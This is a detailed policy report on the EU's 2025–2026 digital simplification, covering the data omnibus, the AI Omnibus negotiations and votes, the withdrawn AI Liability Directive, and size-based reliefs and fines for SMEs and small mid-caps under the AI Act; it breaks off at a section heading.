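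The AI Omnibus became law in eight months, while the data omnibus took eleven months just to get a common position from the member states, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026. The AI Act's August 2026 deadline forced a quick decision on the AI Omnibus, but nothing happens automatically if the data omnibus stalls. The data omnibus also reopens privacy questions that governments and companies have argued over for more than a decade. Five parts of the data omnibus matter most.

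**The definition of personal data.** The GDPR protects information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. The Commission wanted to specify that information is not personal for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if someone else does. For example, a hospital might pseudonymise patient files by replacing names with codes, keep the key and send the files to an AI developer. The files would remain personal data for the hospital, but the GDPR would not apply to the developer's use of them if the developer could not reasonably identify the patients.

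The Commission said it was only writing recent court judgments into the law. The EU's data protection authorities disagreed. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, quotes their warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". One difficulty is that a company's ability to identify people can change, for instance when it buys another data set or gets better software. Files outside the GDPR could therefore come under it within days, and the patients would have no way of knowing. The Council kept the existing definition and instead added rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance to come from the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities work together.

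**AI training.** A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as the person's consent or the company's own "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the person's rights. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest to train AI models because asking everyone who has posted on a website for consent is impractical, but lawyers dispute how broadly it applies. The Commission and the Council both want a new GDPR article confirming that legitimate interest can cover the development and operation of AI (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

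This is the proposal that most directly answers Draghi's 2025 complaint about web data. It might settle less than it appears to, because a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights, and people could still object. Opponents fear that companies and regulators will treat the article as a general licence. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that campaign groups call it a blanket permission. Much would depend on how strictly authorities apply the weighing test, and the new article would not guarantee that all 27 countries apply it alike. The Council would also allow AI developers to use some sensitive data, with additional safeguards.

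Websites generally need consent before they store tracking files, such as cookies, on a visitor's device, which is why they show consent banners. The Commission proposed letting people state their choice once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to respect it. If a visitor refused, the site would have to wait at least six months before asking again.

Consumer and privacy groups, who disliked most of the bill, welcomed the browser setting. Germany and France opposed it because they feared it would hurt European businesses, and the Council dropped it, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The member states would instead lengthen the list of purposes that need no consent, such as measuring a site's audience or keeping a device secure. A site would also have to wait four months after a visitor's choice before asking again. Some banners would disappear,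 though partly because sites could do more without asking. Publishers and small advertisers have a reason to resist the browser setting. If most people refuse tracking with one click, free websites lose income and browser makers gain influence over who can advertise.

A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may have to inform its cybersecurity authority under one law and its data protection authority under another, with different forms and deadlines. The Commission proposed a single EU portal where a company would report an incident once for several laws. It also proposed extending the deadline for reporting a data breach from 72 to 96 hours, and requiring a report only when the breach is likely to create a high risk for people.

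The Council, which represents national governments, replaced the EU portal with one entry point in each member state. A hospital operating in one country would still get most of the benefit. A company with customers in fifteen countries might still have to deal with several portals, although the Council wants common rules for cross-border incidents. The change would keep the fragmentation that Draghi complained about.

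The Commission wants to move the main rules from three data laws into the Data Act, which, for example, gives farmers access to the data their connected tractors collect. The three laws cover the reuse of public-sector data, the movement of non-personal data between countries, and intermediaries that help companies share data. The Council of the EU's *Consultation of the European Central Bank by the Council* (2026) lists them for repeal, together with a 2019 regulation on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. This part of the bill has attracted the least opposition. Companies would have fewer laws to read, but most of the duties in those laws would continue.

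Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl notes that Germany would have liked the Commission to study the likely effects first. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the draft as largely preserving GDPR safeguards on people's rights and on automated decisions. In October the political groups still disagreed widely. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, so trilogues can hardly start before then, and the data omnibus is unlikely to become law before mid-2027.

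The AI Act could also change again. The Commission's version of the data omnibus did not amend it, but the Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), names the Act in the bill's title as one of the laws to amend.

Few interested groups are happy with the bill. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the technology industry, called the Commission's proposal "largely an administrative clean-up" in *Digital omnibus* (2026). The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was then backing away from even that. Civil society groups described the Digital Omnibus package as the greatest setback for digital rights in the EU's history.

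Supramundane Agency's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether a change makes the rules more predictable. By that standard, it finds that a few of the data provisions are real simplifications and that a larger number would work against the Commission's own aims. Uncertainty favours large companies, which have the resources to cope with it. By the same test, the changed definition of personal data was a doubtful simplification, because it would have removed duties from some companies only after each had worked out whether it could identify the people in its files.

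None of the five changes deals with Draghi's main complaint about the GDPR, that member states apply it differently.

### The digital fitness check

The omnibus is supposed to be only a first step. When the Commission presented it in November 2025, it also opened a consultation, which ran until March 2026, for a "digital fitness check". A fitness check is an evaluation of a group of laws together. This one covers the EU's digital rules as a whole, including how they overlap, their combined cost and whether they help or hinder competitiveness.

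The check comes closest to the review that Draghi wanted before any new proposals, and it can find problems that an evaluation of a single law would miss. For example, five laws may each require a sensible risk assessment, but a company that must write all five repeats most of the work. The Commission started the check on the day it proposed to amend two of the most important laws it covers, so the findings could not inform those proposals, though they could still shape the next ones. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, announced plans for a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*.

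### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission has also reduced future regulation by withdrawing pending bills. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counts 18 withdrawals in the Commission's latest annual programme. The most important withdrawal for AI came earlier, on 11 February 2025, when the Commission announced that it would drop the AI Liability Directive, which it had proposed in September 2022. It published its simplification targets the same day.

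The directive was meant to help people sue for compensation for harm caused by an AI system. In most European countries, a claimant must normally prove that somebody was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when the evidence is inside software the claimant cannot inspect. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If the claimant showed that a company had breached a relevant duty, the court could also, under certain conditions, have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

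The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the bill was that it saw no prospect of agreement. Member states and industry had questioned whether the bill was necessary, since the EU had just revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software. The Commission wrote on the same day that a lack of political progress can motivate a withdrawal, but that simplification is often a consideration too. Both reasons probably applied here. The withdrawal did not lower any existing costs, because the bill had never become law, but it spared companies the prospect of becoming easier to sue.

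The revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defective software without requiring the victim to prove fault. But it covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone hurt by a faulty surgical robot can use it but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a CV-sorting system can't. The applicant has to rely on national liability law, the GDPR or anti-discrimination law. The documentation and oversight that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems would have been an important source of evidence in such a case, but the AI Omnibus has postponed those duties until December 2027.

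## Why did the Commission reopen the AI Act, and how did its proposal become the May 2026 deal?

In July 2025 the Commission was still ruling out any delay to the AI Act. In November it proposed postponing the Act's strictest duties and changing several others. It blamed late standards and unprepared national authorities. Those problems explain the postponement well, but they don't adequately explain much of the rest of the bill.

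### The official reasons

Parliament and the Council give their reasons in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open the final regulation. In recital 2, they write that delays to standards and to national supervision had made the burden of complying "heavier than expected". In recital 40, they argue that without standards, guidance and authorities, keeping the start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk rules risked increasing costs significantly and made it doubtful that the rules could be applied effectively.

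The standards were running late. The Commission had requested them before lawmakers agreed on the text of the Act. In spring 2026 the committee drafting them indicated that the full set might not be ready before December, according to a Morrison Foerster note cited by longform.social. The law firm's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses consistently say they need at least 12 months to comply with even one standard, and the high-risk rules will involve many.

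The supply of assessors was a separate problem. Some high-risk systems need approval from an independent assessor, known as a notified body, which must itself be designated for the task. In slides for national governments, published by the Council of the European Union, Commission officials warned that there might be too few notified bodies when the rules started. Manufacturers could then be unable to get compliant products approved.

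Governments were partly responsible for this, since they were supposed to appoint the national authorities. They then voted in the Council to postpone the rules, partly because those authorities were missing.

Late standards explain only part of the bill. The duty to ensure AI literacy among staff had applied since February 2025 and did not depend on any standard, yet the Commission proposed to lift it from companies. Niestadt's briefing for Parliament gives the Commission's estimate that the bill would save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that maximum, €222.75 million, would come from the literacy change. Postponing the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million.

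Lawmakers could also have passed a law that only moved the dates, as they had done for batteries in July 2025. The decision to do more had other causes.

### Pressure from companies, governments and Washington

Companies had asked for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE says in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it began campaigning to simplify the Act in early 2025 and made detailed recommendations that June. In early July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause or grace period.

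The Commission changed its position over the next four months. Its call for evidence on the digital package ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025 and drew 513 responses. Several business groups asked for later dates for the high-risk rules, while campaign groups and members of the public disputed the need for a delay. According to Niestadt, small companies mostly asked for guidance, support tools and simpler ways to comply "rather than legal changes". The Commission's bill prioritised what the larger business groups had requested, although it also promised a long list of guidelines.

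National governments also pushed for simpler rules. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, made simpler digital rules a priority in June. On 23 October the leaders of all the member states asked the Commission to "swiftly bring forward further ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital law. The consultation on that package had closed by then, so the leaders were asking the Commission to speed up a bill it was already preparing.

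American influence is harder to assess. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the Trump administration criticised the AI Act and pressed the Commission in trade talks to remove rules it considered too restrictive for US companies. When negotiators reached their deal in May 2026, some critics described it as Europe giving in to Big Tech, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

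The bill's contents give this explanation only limited support. The most obvious target for American demands would have been the duties for general-purpose models, which fall heavily on developers such as OpenAI and Google. The Commission left those duties in force and proposed to give its own AI Office more power over systems built on such models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules. But it also wanted a year's grace period for marking AI-generated content on systems already on sale, and the final law allows four months. American pressure may still have made the Commission more willing to reopen the Act at all, though the bill's text cannot show this.

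Draghi's influence is easy to find in what politicians and commentators said, but not in the legal reasoning. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's proposal does not name him, and neither do recitals 2 and 40 of the final law. The memorandum refers instead to the February 2025 policy paper that set the targets for cutting administrative costs.

Sources outside the legal text explicitly link the proposal to Draghi's report. In *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (2025), written for Parliament's research service, Marcelin presents the digital proposals as following from the report. Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change* calls the package a direct response to Draghi's finding on overregulation. It also points out that the Commission opened its call for evidence on the same day that Draghi called for a pause at a conference. Officials had prepared the consultation beforehand,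 so his speech cannot have prompted it, but it did make a delay easier to defend.

The late standards best explain why the Commission acted when it did and why it chose to postpone the high-risk rules. The simplification programme, which Draghi strongly influenced, best explains why the Commission also proposed other cuts. Companies and governments had asked for both the postponement and the cuts. American pressure is well documented, but there is little evidence that it changed any particular provision.

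### A start date tied to the standards

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have delayed the high-risk rules until companies had the means to comply. The Commission would first have issued a decision confirming that enough support was available, in the form of harmonised standards, other technical specifications or official guidelines. The rules would have applied six months later to the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and twelve months later to the regulated products in Annex I. Without that decision, they would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

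For example, suppose the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready. A company selling CV-sorting software would have had to comply by 1 September 2027, and the maker of a surgical robot by 1 March 2028. If the confirmation had come on 1 October 2027, the software company would have had only two months instead of six, because the final date for compliance was 2 December.

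The idea addressed the official problem directly by making the date depend on the missing standards, but it meant that nobody could know the date in advance. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* calls this a moving target for businesses, because the Commission could start the countdown earlier than they expected. Six months was also half the minimum that companies told Morrison Foerster they needed for one standard.

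Industry was divided over the remedy. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to keep the link to standards and official guidance. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA preferred fixed dates and proposed the two the Commission had intended as final limits.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which normally compares the options for a law. It argued that the amendments were technical and left no options worth comparing, but the disagreement over the start date suggests that there were at least two options.

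### Where the Council and Parliament stood

The member states agreed their position on 13 March 2026. They kept most of the Commission's bill but replaced the conditional start with fixed dates, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Parliament chose the same dates. Two members, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led its work. The two responsible committees approved their report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament approved it on 26 March by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions.

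In *EU AI Omnibus deal reached more clarity on AI Act obligations*, the British industry association techUK credits the fixed dates with giving companies greater legal certainty. A company can plan its budget and testing around a known date. But fixed dates also shift the risk of further delay onto companies. In recital 40, lawmakers write that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they do not provide for a later start if it doesn't. Companies would then have to comply without standards, or the EU would have to amend the Act again.

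The Council and Parliament also rejected the Commission's plan to abolish a registration duty. Under the original Act, a provider whose software is used in a sensitive area can conclude that it is not high-risk, for instance because it only converts CVs into a standard format, but must still register it in the public EU database of high-risk systems. The EU's data protection authorities and civil society groups objected to the Commission's plan. The provider decides for itself that the strict rules do not apply, and without the register outsiders may never learn of the decision. The Council and Parliament restored the duty in a simpler form.

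They also added a ban, which the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material.

The Commission wanted to replace companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage training. The Council largely kept that approach, but Parliament wanted companies to keep a lighter duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

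None of these points was likely to block the bill. According to iubenda's *AI Omnibus trilogue collapses*, negotiators had agreed in principle on the December 2027 date, the new ban and simpler registration before they met on 28 April. The remaining dispute was over products already covered by their own safety laws.

### Why the April talks failed

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. Manufacturers of products in Section A, which include medical devices, toys and lifts, must follow both the product's own safety law and the AI Act. Very little of the AI Act applies directly to products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into the laws for those products. Moving a product from Section A to Section B therefore changes which law the manufacturer has to follow and who will write its AI requirements.

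Machinery was in Section A. For example, a factory robot might use an AI camera system to stop its arm when a worker comes close. Under the original Act, the robot's maker would have had to meet both the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Parliament wanted to move machinery, medical devices and other products out of the Act's direct scope. According to the EU AI Act Newsletter, citing Politico, the main supporters were the centre-right in Parliament, backed by Germany.

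VDMA, the German machine builders' association, insisted that at least the Machinery Regulation should move to Section B. In a statement carried by PlasticPortal.eu, it argued that machine safety was already strictly regulated, including where machines use AI, and that a second set of rules would burden small and medium-sized manufacturers. It said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a complicated compromise.

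Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised at the Hanover industrial fair on 19 April 2026 to exempt industrial AI, where possible, from a regulatory "straightjacket", according to Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation* (2026). He argued that industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI because it would raise productivity and cut costs. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that by 23 April the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI. Despite Germany's defeat in the Council, the centre-right could still pursue looser rules through Parliament.

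The Commission also opposed the exemption, and even Parliament's negotiators had doubts. McNamara accepted the case for reducing overlaps but warned that handling AI through separate product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying", according to Casovan in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. More than 40 civil society organisations raised the same concern. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European work on AI standards, feared that structural changes to the high-risk rules would invalidate some of the foundations of several years' work on the standards, whose lateness was the bill's main justification.

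Both sides had a point about the overlap. The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to build its checks into their existing risk and quality systems, so they would not have had to do everything twice. They would still have had to work out how the two laws fitted together, which is harder for a firm with 80 employees than for Siemens. But an ordinary machine-safety test may miss the ways AI fails. For example, a camera system trained on pictures of standing workers might not recognise one who is kneeling. The main question was whether the Machinery Regulation would come to cover such failures, and how soon.

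The negotiators met for about 12 hours on 28 April without reaching a deal. "It was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament," said an official from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council (The Next Web, *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes*, 2026). All the negotiators wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, which were then about three months from taking effect.

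### How 7 May settled it

The second attempt took nine hours and ended in the early morning of 7 May. Negotiators moved machinery to Section B and left the other products in Section A. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for regulated products start. Lawmakers wrote in recital 42 that the protection should be consistent with the AI Act's.

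For medical devices, toys and the rest, the negotiators instead agreed that the Commission may limit an AI Act requirement where the product's own law already protects people equally well. It would do so through a delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts under powers granted in a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. This power came out of the talks. In the negotiators' comparison table of 8 May, the recital describing it appears in the agreed text but in none of the three institutions' starting texts. The power allowed the Council and the Commission to keep these products within the Act, while giving Parliament a route to fewer overlaps later.

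Lawmakers singled out machinery, citing "the specific nature of machinery" in recital 42, but did not explain what sets it apart from lifts or medical equipment. Germany's lobbying is the likelier reason. In *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Bracy reports that Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's reach over industry. Medical device makers had made a similar complaint but got much less. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) praised the result for machinery but objected that medical technology firms, 95% of them small or fast-growing companies, would still face two overlapping laws.

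| Disputed point | Commission, November 2025 | Council, 13 March 2026 | Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Agreed on 7 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | 6 or 12 months after standards or other support are ready; by 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) at the latest | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same fixed dates | Fixed dates |
| AI literacy | Commission and member states promote it; companies lose their duty | Largely as the Commission proposed | Companies support their staff's literacy | Companies must take steps to support it, with public help |
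| Registering systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Abolish | Keep, simplified | Keep, simplified | Keep, simplified |
| Machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Stays, with guidance on overlaps | Moves to its own safety law, along with other products | Only machinery moves |
| Intimate deepfakes | No new ban | Ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

On three of the five points, the Council and Parliament had agreed before the trilogues began, and the Commission's version was not adopted. On literacy, the deal followed Parliament's approach. This also affects the Commission's savings estimate, because the largest saving in it was based on companies having no literacy duty.

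Few who had lobbied on the bill were satisfied. CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the return of the register but said the deal removed protections the EU had only just adopted. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German centre-right member of Parliament, considered the changes positive but minor and thought EU digital law still needed a major overhaul.

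### The votes

The member states' ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May. Parliament's two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

The full Parliament voted on 16 June. Patriots for Europe, a hard-right group, first tried to have the agreement rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions. Members then approved it by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The breakdown comes from HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

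| Political group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Patriots for Europe (hard right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
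| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three groups to the right of the European People's Party accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions, and Agence Europe reports that all three thought the bill did too little to simplify the rules. Renew shared that complaint but mostly voted in favour. The Greens and the Left, by contrast, saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though both welcomed the ban on intimate deepfakes. Most Greens voted for the bill, while most of the Left voted against it.

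Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, while abstentions had risen by 151. This was probably in part because Parliament's March position offered a much wider exemption for regulated products, and members who had wanted it were less willing to vote for one limited to machinery.

Support also varied by nationality. Of the 90 German members who voted, 66 supported the bill. Of the 73 French members, only 7 supported it and 57 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French liberals and socialists largely declined to support the text, although most of their European colleagues voted for it.

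This vote replaced Parliament's amendments of 26 March with the negotiated text. The Council accepted that text unchanged on 29 June, the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July.

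## Which businesses get lighter obligations, and how much lighter?

The AI Omnibus lightens some duties only for SMEs and small mid-caps. SMEs already had most of these reliefs under the original AI Act. Parliament and the Council extended several of them to small mid-caps and opened the quality management relief to more SMEs. The clearest gain is a much lower maximum fine for small mid-caps. The other reliefs mostly simplify paperwork, and two of the most useful depend on a form and guidelines that the Commission must write.

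### Who counts as an SME or a small mid-cap

The original Act gave relief to SMEs without defining them. The AI Omnibus adds definitions that refer to two European Commission recommendations. *Definition of micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2003) sets the limits for micro, small and medium-sized companies, and *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) sets those for small mid-caps.

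| Class | Employees | Turnover | Balance sheet | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million | 24.2 million |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million | 1.4 million |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million | 211,000 |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million | About 38,000 |
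| Large | Any company above these limits | | | About 5,400 |

To be an SME, a company has to be below the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits. A software firm with 200 employees, a turnover of €80 million and a balance sheet of €30 million therefore qualifies.

The company numbers come from EUbusiness, which sorts firms only by number of employees, so they roughly match the legal classes. SMEs make up more than 99.8% of all the companies. The new category covers nearly nine in ten of the companies that EU law used to treat as large, leaving only about 5,400 without size-based relief. Most companies in every class have never developed an AI system, and these figures do not show how many sell high-risk ones.

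According to recital 6 of the European Union's final text, small mid-caps tend to grow faster than SMEs and to be more innovative and more digital, but they "face challenges similar to SMEs in relation to administrative burden". Lawmakers therefore concluded that a company that outgrows the SME limits should not have to meet all the rules for large companies at once. The recital cites no evidence that the AI Act's duties in particular discourage companies from growing.

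A firm's size also depends on who owns it. If another company holds between 25% and 50% of a firm, the two are normally "partner enterprises", and the firm must add that percentage of the owner's staff and turnover to its own. If a carmaker with 10,000 employees buys 30% of an AI developer with 100, the developer counts as having 3,100 employees and is too big for either category. If one company controls the other, they are "linked enterprises", and the firm must add all of the other company's staff and turnover. Without these rules, a large technology company could put its hiring software into a ten-person subsidiary and claim the reliefs.

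Venture capital firms and universities are among the investors that can hold 25% or more of a company without becoming its partners, as long as they do not control it. This exception matters for AI start-ups, which often sell large stakes to venture capital funds. The AI Act has no separate size test for start-ups, so a start-up that grows too big loses the reliefs like any other company.

The European Commission's SME definition includes rules for counting staff as well as the two-year rule for losing SME status. Part-time and seasonal workers count as fractions of an employee, and apprentices do not count. According to the Council of the European Union, the definition of small mid-caps also has rules on reference years and on partner and linked enterprises.

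Neither definition requires a company to be European. A Californian start-up with 80 employees can use the simplified documentation form on the same terms as one in Lyon. Only priority access to national test environments depends on having an office or branch in the EU.

The size limits for small mid-caps may soon differ between EU laws. On 9 June 2026, negotiators on Omnibus IV provisionally agreed on limits of 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or a balance sheet of €172 million, according to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* (2026). The AI Act's definition refers to the Commission's 2025 recommendation, so the deal does not automatically change it. Unless the Commission raises the limits in the recommendation or lawmakers amend the Act again, a company with 900 employees could be a small mid-cap under the laws in Omnibus IV and a large company under the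 AI Act.

### Documentation and quality management

Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must write technical documentation that lets authorities check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. Under Article 11, SMEs could already provide this information "in a simplified manner", and small mid-caps now can too. The Commission must create a form for this, which notified bodies must accept when they assess a system.

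The form simplifies how a company presents the information, but the company must still include every element in Annex IV. A company that sells CV-sorting software must still test whether the software rejects women more often than men, even if it can report the result in two pages instead of twenty. Providers of any size must also keep the documentation for ten years.

A company that chooses the simplified route must use the Commission's form. It cannot expect an assessor to accept a shorter document of its own, so the relief has little value until the form exists. The same form has to suit both a start-up with five employees and a manufacturer with 700.

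The second set of paperwork concerns the quality management system, the written policies and procedures a provider uses to make sure it follows the law. Article 17 lists 13 aspects of this system, including testing, data management, incident reporting and who is responsible for what. The AI Omnibus now specifies that providers should apply them in proportion to their size, "in particular" if they are SMEs or small mid-caps.

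ACT (2026), a trade group for small technology firms, lists proportionality under Article 17 among the benefits that small mid-caps have gained. The gain is slight, because the original Act already required proportionality for every provider. The new wording may help a small mid-cap argue with an inspector who expects the procedures of a multinational, but every provider must still be as rigorous as compliance requires.

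Article 63 lets some companies meet certain parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. The original Act offered this only to microenterprises, so a company lost the option when it grew past nine employees. The AI Omnibus extends it to all SMEs, so about 1.6 million more companies could qualify if they develop a high-risk system. Small mid-caps remain excluded.

SMEs qualify for the relief in Article 63 only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. Under the general size test, a company with a small sister firm adds the two firms' figures together and may still be an SME, but Article 63 excludes it. A 40-person developer in Lisbon that sets up a wholly owned subsidiary to sell in Spain loses the relief, even if the subsidiary employs only three people, because the subsidiary is a linked enterprise. This is an odd result for a reform meant to help companies grow, since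 opening a subsidiary is a common way to enter another country.

The Commission must write guidelines on which parts of the quality management system a company may simplify, and these cannot reduce the level of protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that lawmakers kept a list of duties that Article 63 does not relax. SMEs must still manage risks, check their data, keep logs, provide for human oversight, meet the accuracy and security requirements, monitor the AI system after sale and report serious incidents.

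### Sandboxes, fees and advice

The original Act required member states to give SMEs priority in national regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision. The AI Omnibus did not extend that priority to small mid-caps, but it allows the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox where both SMEs and small mid-caps would have priority.

The EU-level sandbox will probably help few small companies. It is limited to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A 30-person firm that builds a tutoring tool on a model from OpenAI or Mistral fits neither category, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox instead.

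ACT expects the new testing options to reduce risks for its members in health, finance and education technology. That may be true of the wider rules on testing products in real-world conditions, which apply to companies of any size. The EU-level sandbox is less likely to help health technology companies, because medical devices are mostly outside the AI Office's remit. ACT calls access to the sandbox "a promise, not yet a guarantee", since the entry requirements are still unclear. The AI Office is also not obliged to create it.

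Lawmakers kept two existing advantages for SMEs only. Assessors must take an SME's size into account when they set their fees, and national governments must offer SMEs training and a channel for questions about the Act. The lower fees matter most to makers of regulated products such as medical devices. Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessor, so a developer of hiring or exam-scoring software would pay no assessment fee.

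The changes to advice for small mid-caps are modest. The Commission must pay particular attention to their needs when it writes guidelines, as it already had to for SMEs. National authorities may, but need not, advise them on how to apply the Act.

### Fines

The AI Act sets each maximum fine as two figures, a fixed amount and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies, but it has always been the lower one for SMEs. Paragraph 6a of Article 99, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII Penalties* identifies as an addition, extends the lower limit to small mid-caps for all fines except those for banned practices.

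Take a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million that breaches one of its duties as the provider of a high-risk system. The two figures for this offence are €15 million and 3% of turnover:

3% × €120 million = €3.6 million

old maximum = the higher of €15 million and €3.6 million = €15 million

new maximum = the lower of €15 million and €3.6 million = €3.6 million

The maximum fine has fallen by 76%. For giving an authority misleading information, it has fallen from €7.5 million to 1% of turnover, which here is €1.2 million.

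There is a good argument for this change. The old maximum fine for a high-risk breach was 12.5% of this company's turnover, compared with 3% for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. The fixed amount was meant to make sure that fines hurt, but it exposed mid-sized companies to larger fines, relative to turnover, than the largest companies faced. Large companies with a turnover below €500 million are still in that position, because €15 million is more than 3% of their turnover.

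The lower limit on fines for small mid-caps also covers companies that only use AI, because the same paragraph of Article 99 sets the fines for deployers of high-risk systems and for breaches of the transparency rules, such as failing to tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Most of those transparency rules have applied since August 2026, so the lower limit is the only relief here that small mid-caps already benefit from. The simplified paperwork will matter only when the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

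The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, and small mid-caps still face whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap with an annual turnover of €120 million, that is €35 million, or 29% of turnover. The maximum therefore rises sharply when a company outgrows the SME category. An SME with a turnover of €50 million faces at most €3.5 million, the lower of the two figures. If it grows into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €55 million, its maximum becomes €35 million, nearly two thirds of its turnover.

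Lawmakers do not explain this exception. In recital 6 they write only that SME relief should extend to small mid-caps where appropriate and without weakening the Act's protection. Keeping the full fine for the most harmful practices fits that aim, but then it is hard to see why SMEs should have a lower limit for the same conduct. A ten-person company earning €2 million a year from an app that makes fake nude images of real people would face a maximum fine of €140,000 under the Act. Authorities could also order the app off the market, and its makers might face prosecution.

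A company's actual fine can be lower than the limit. An authority has to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate, how large the company is and, for an SME or small mid-cap, whether it could survive the penalty. Under the old rules, few regulators would have fined a company earning €120 million the full €15 million for incomplete documentation. A lower maximum still matters to the company's insurers, investors and board, who have to plan for the worst case.

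Companies that develop general-purpose models face a separate rule on fines, which has no lower cap for smaller companies. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up that trains its own language model and has an annual turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined three times that amount.

### One company as it grows

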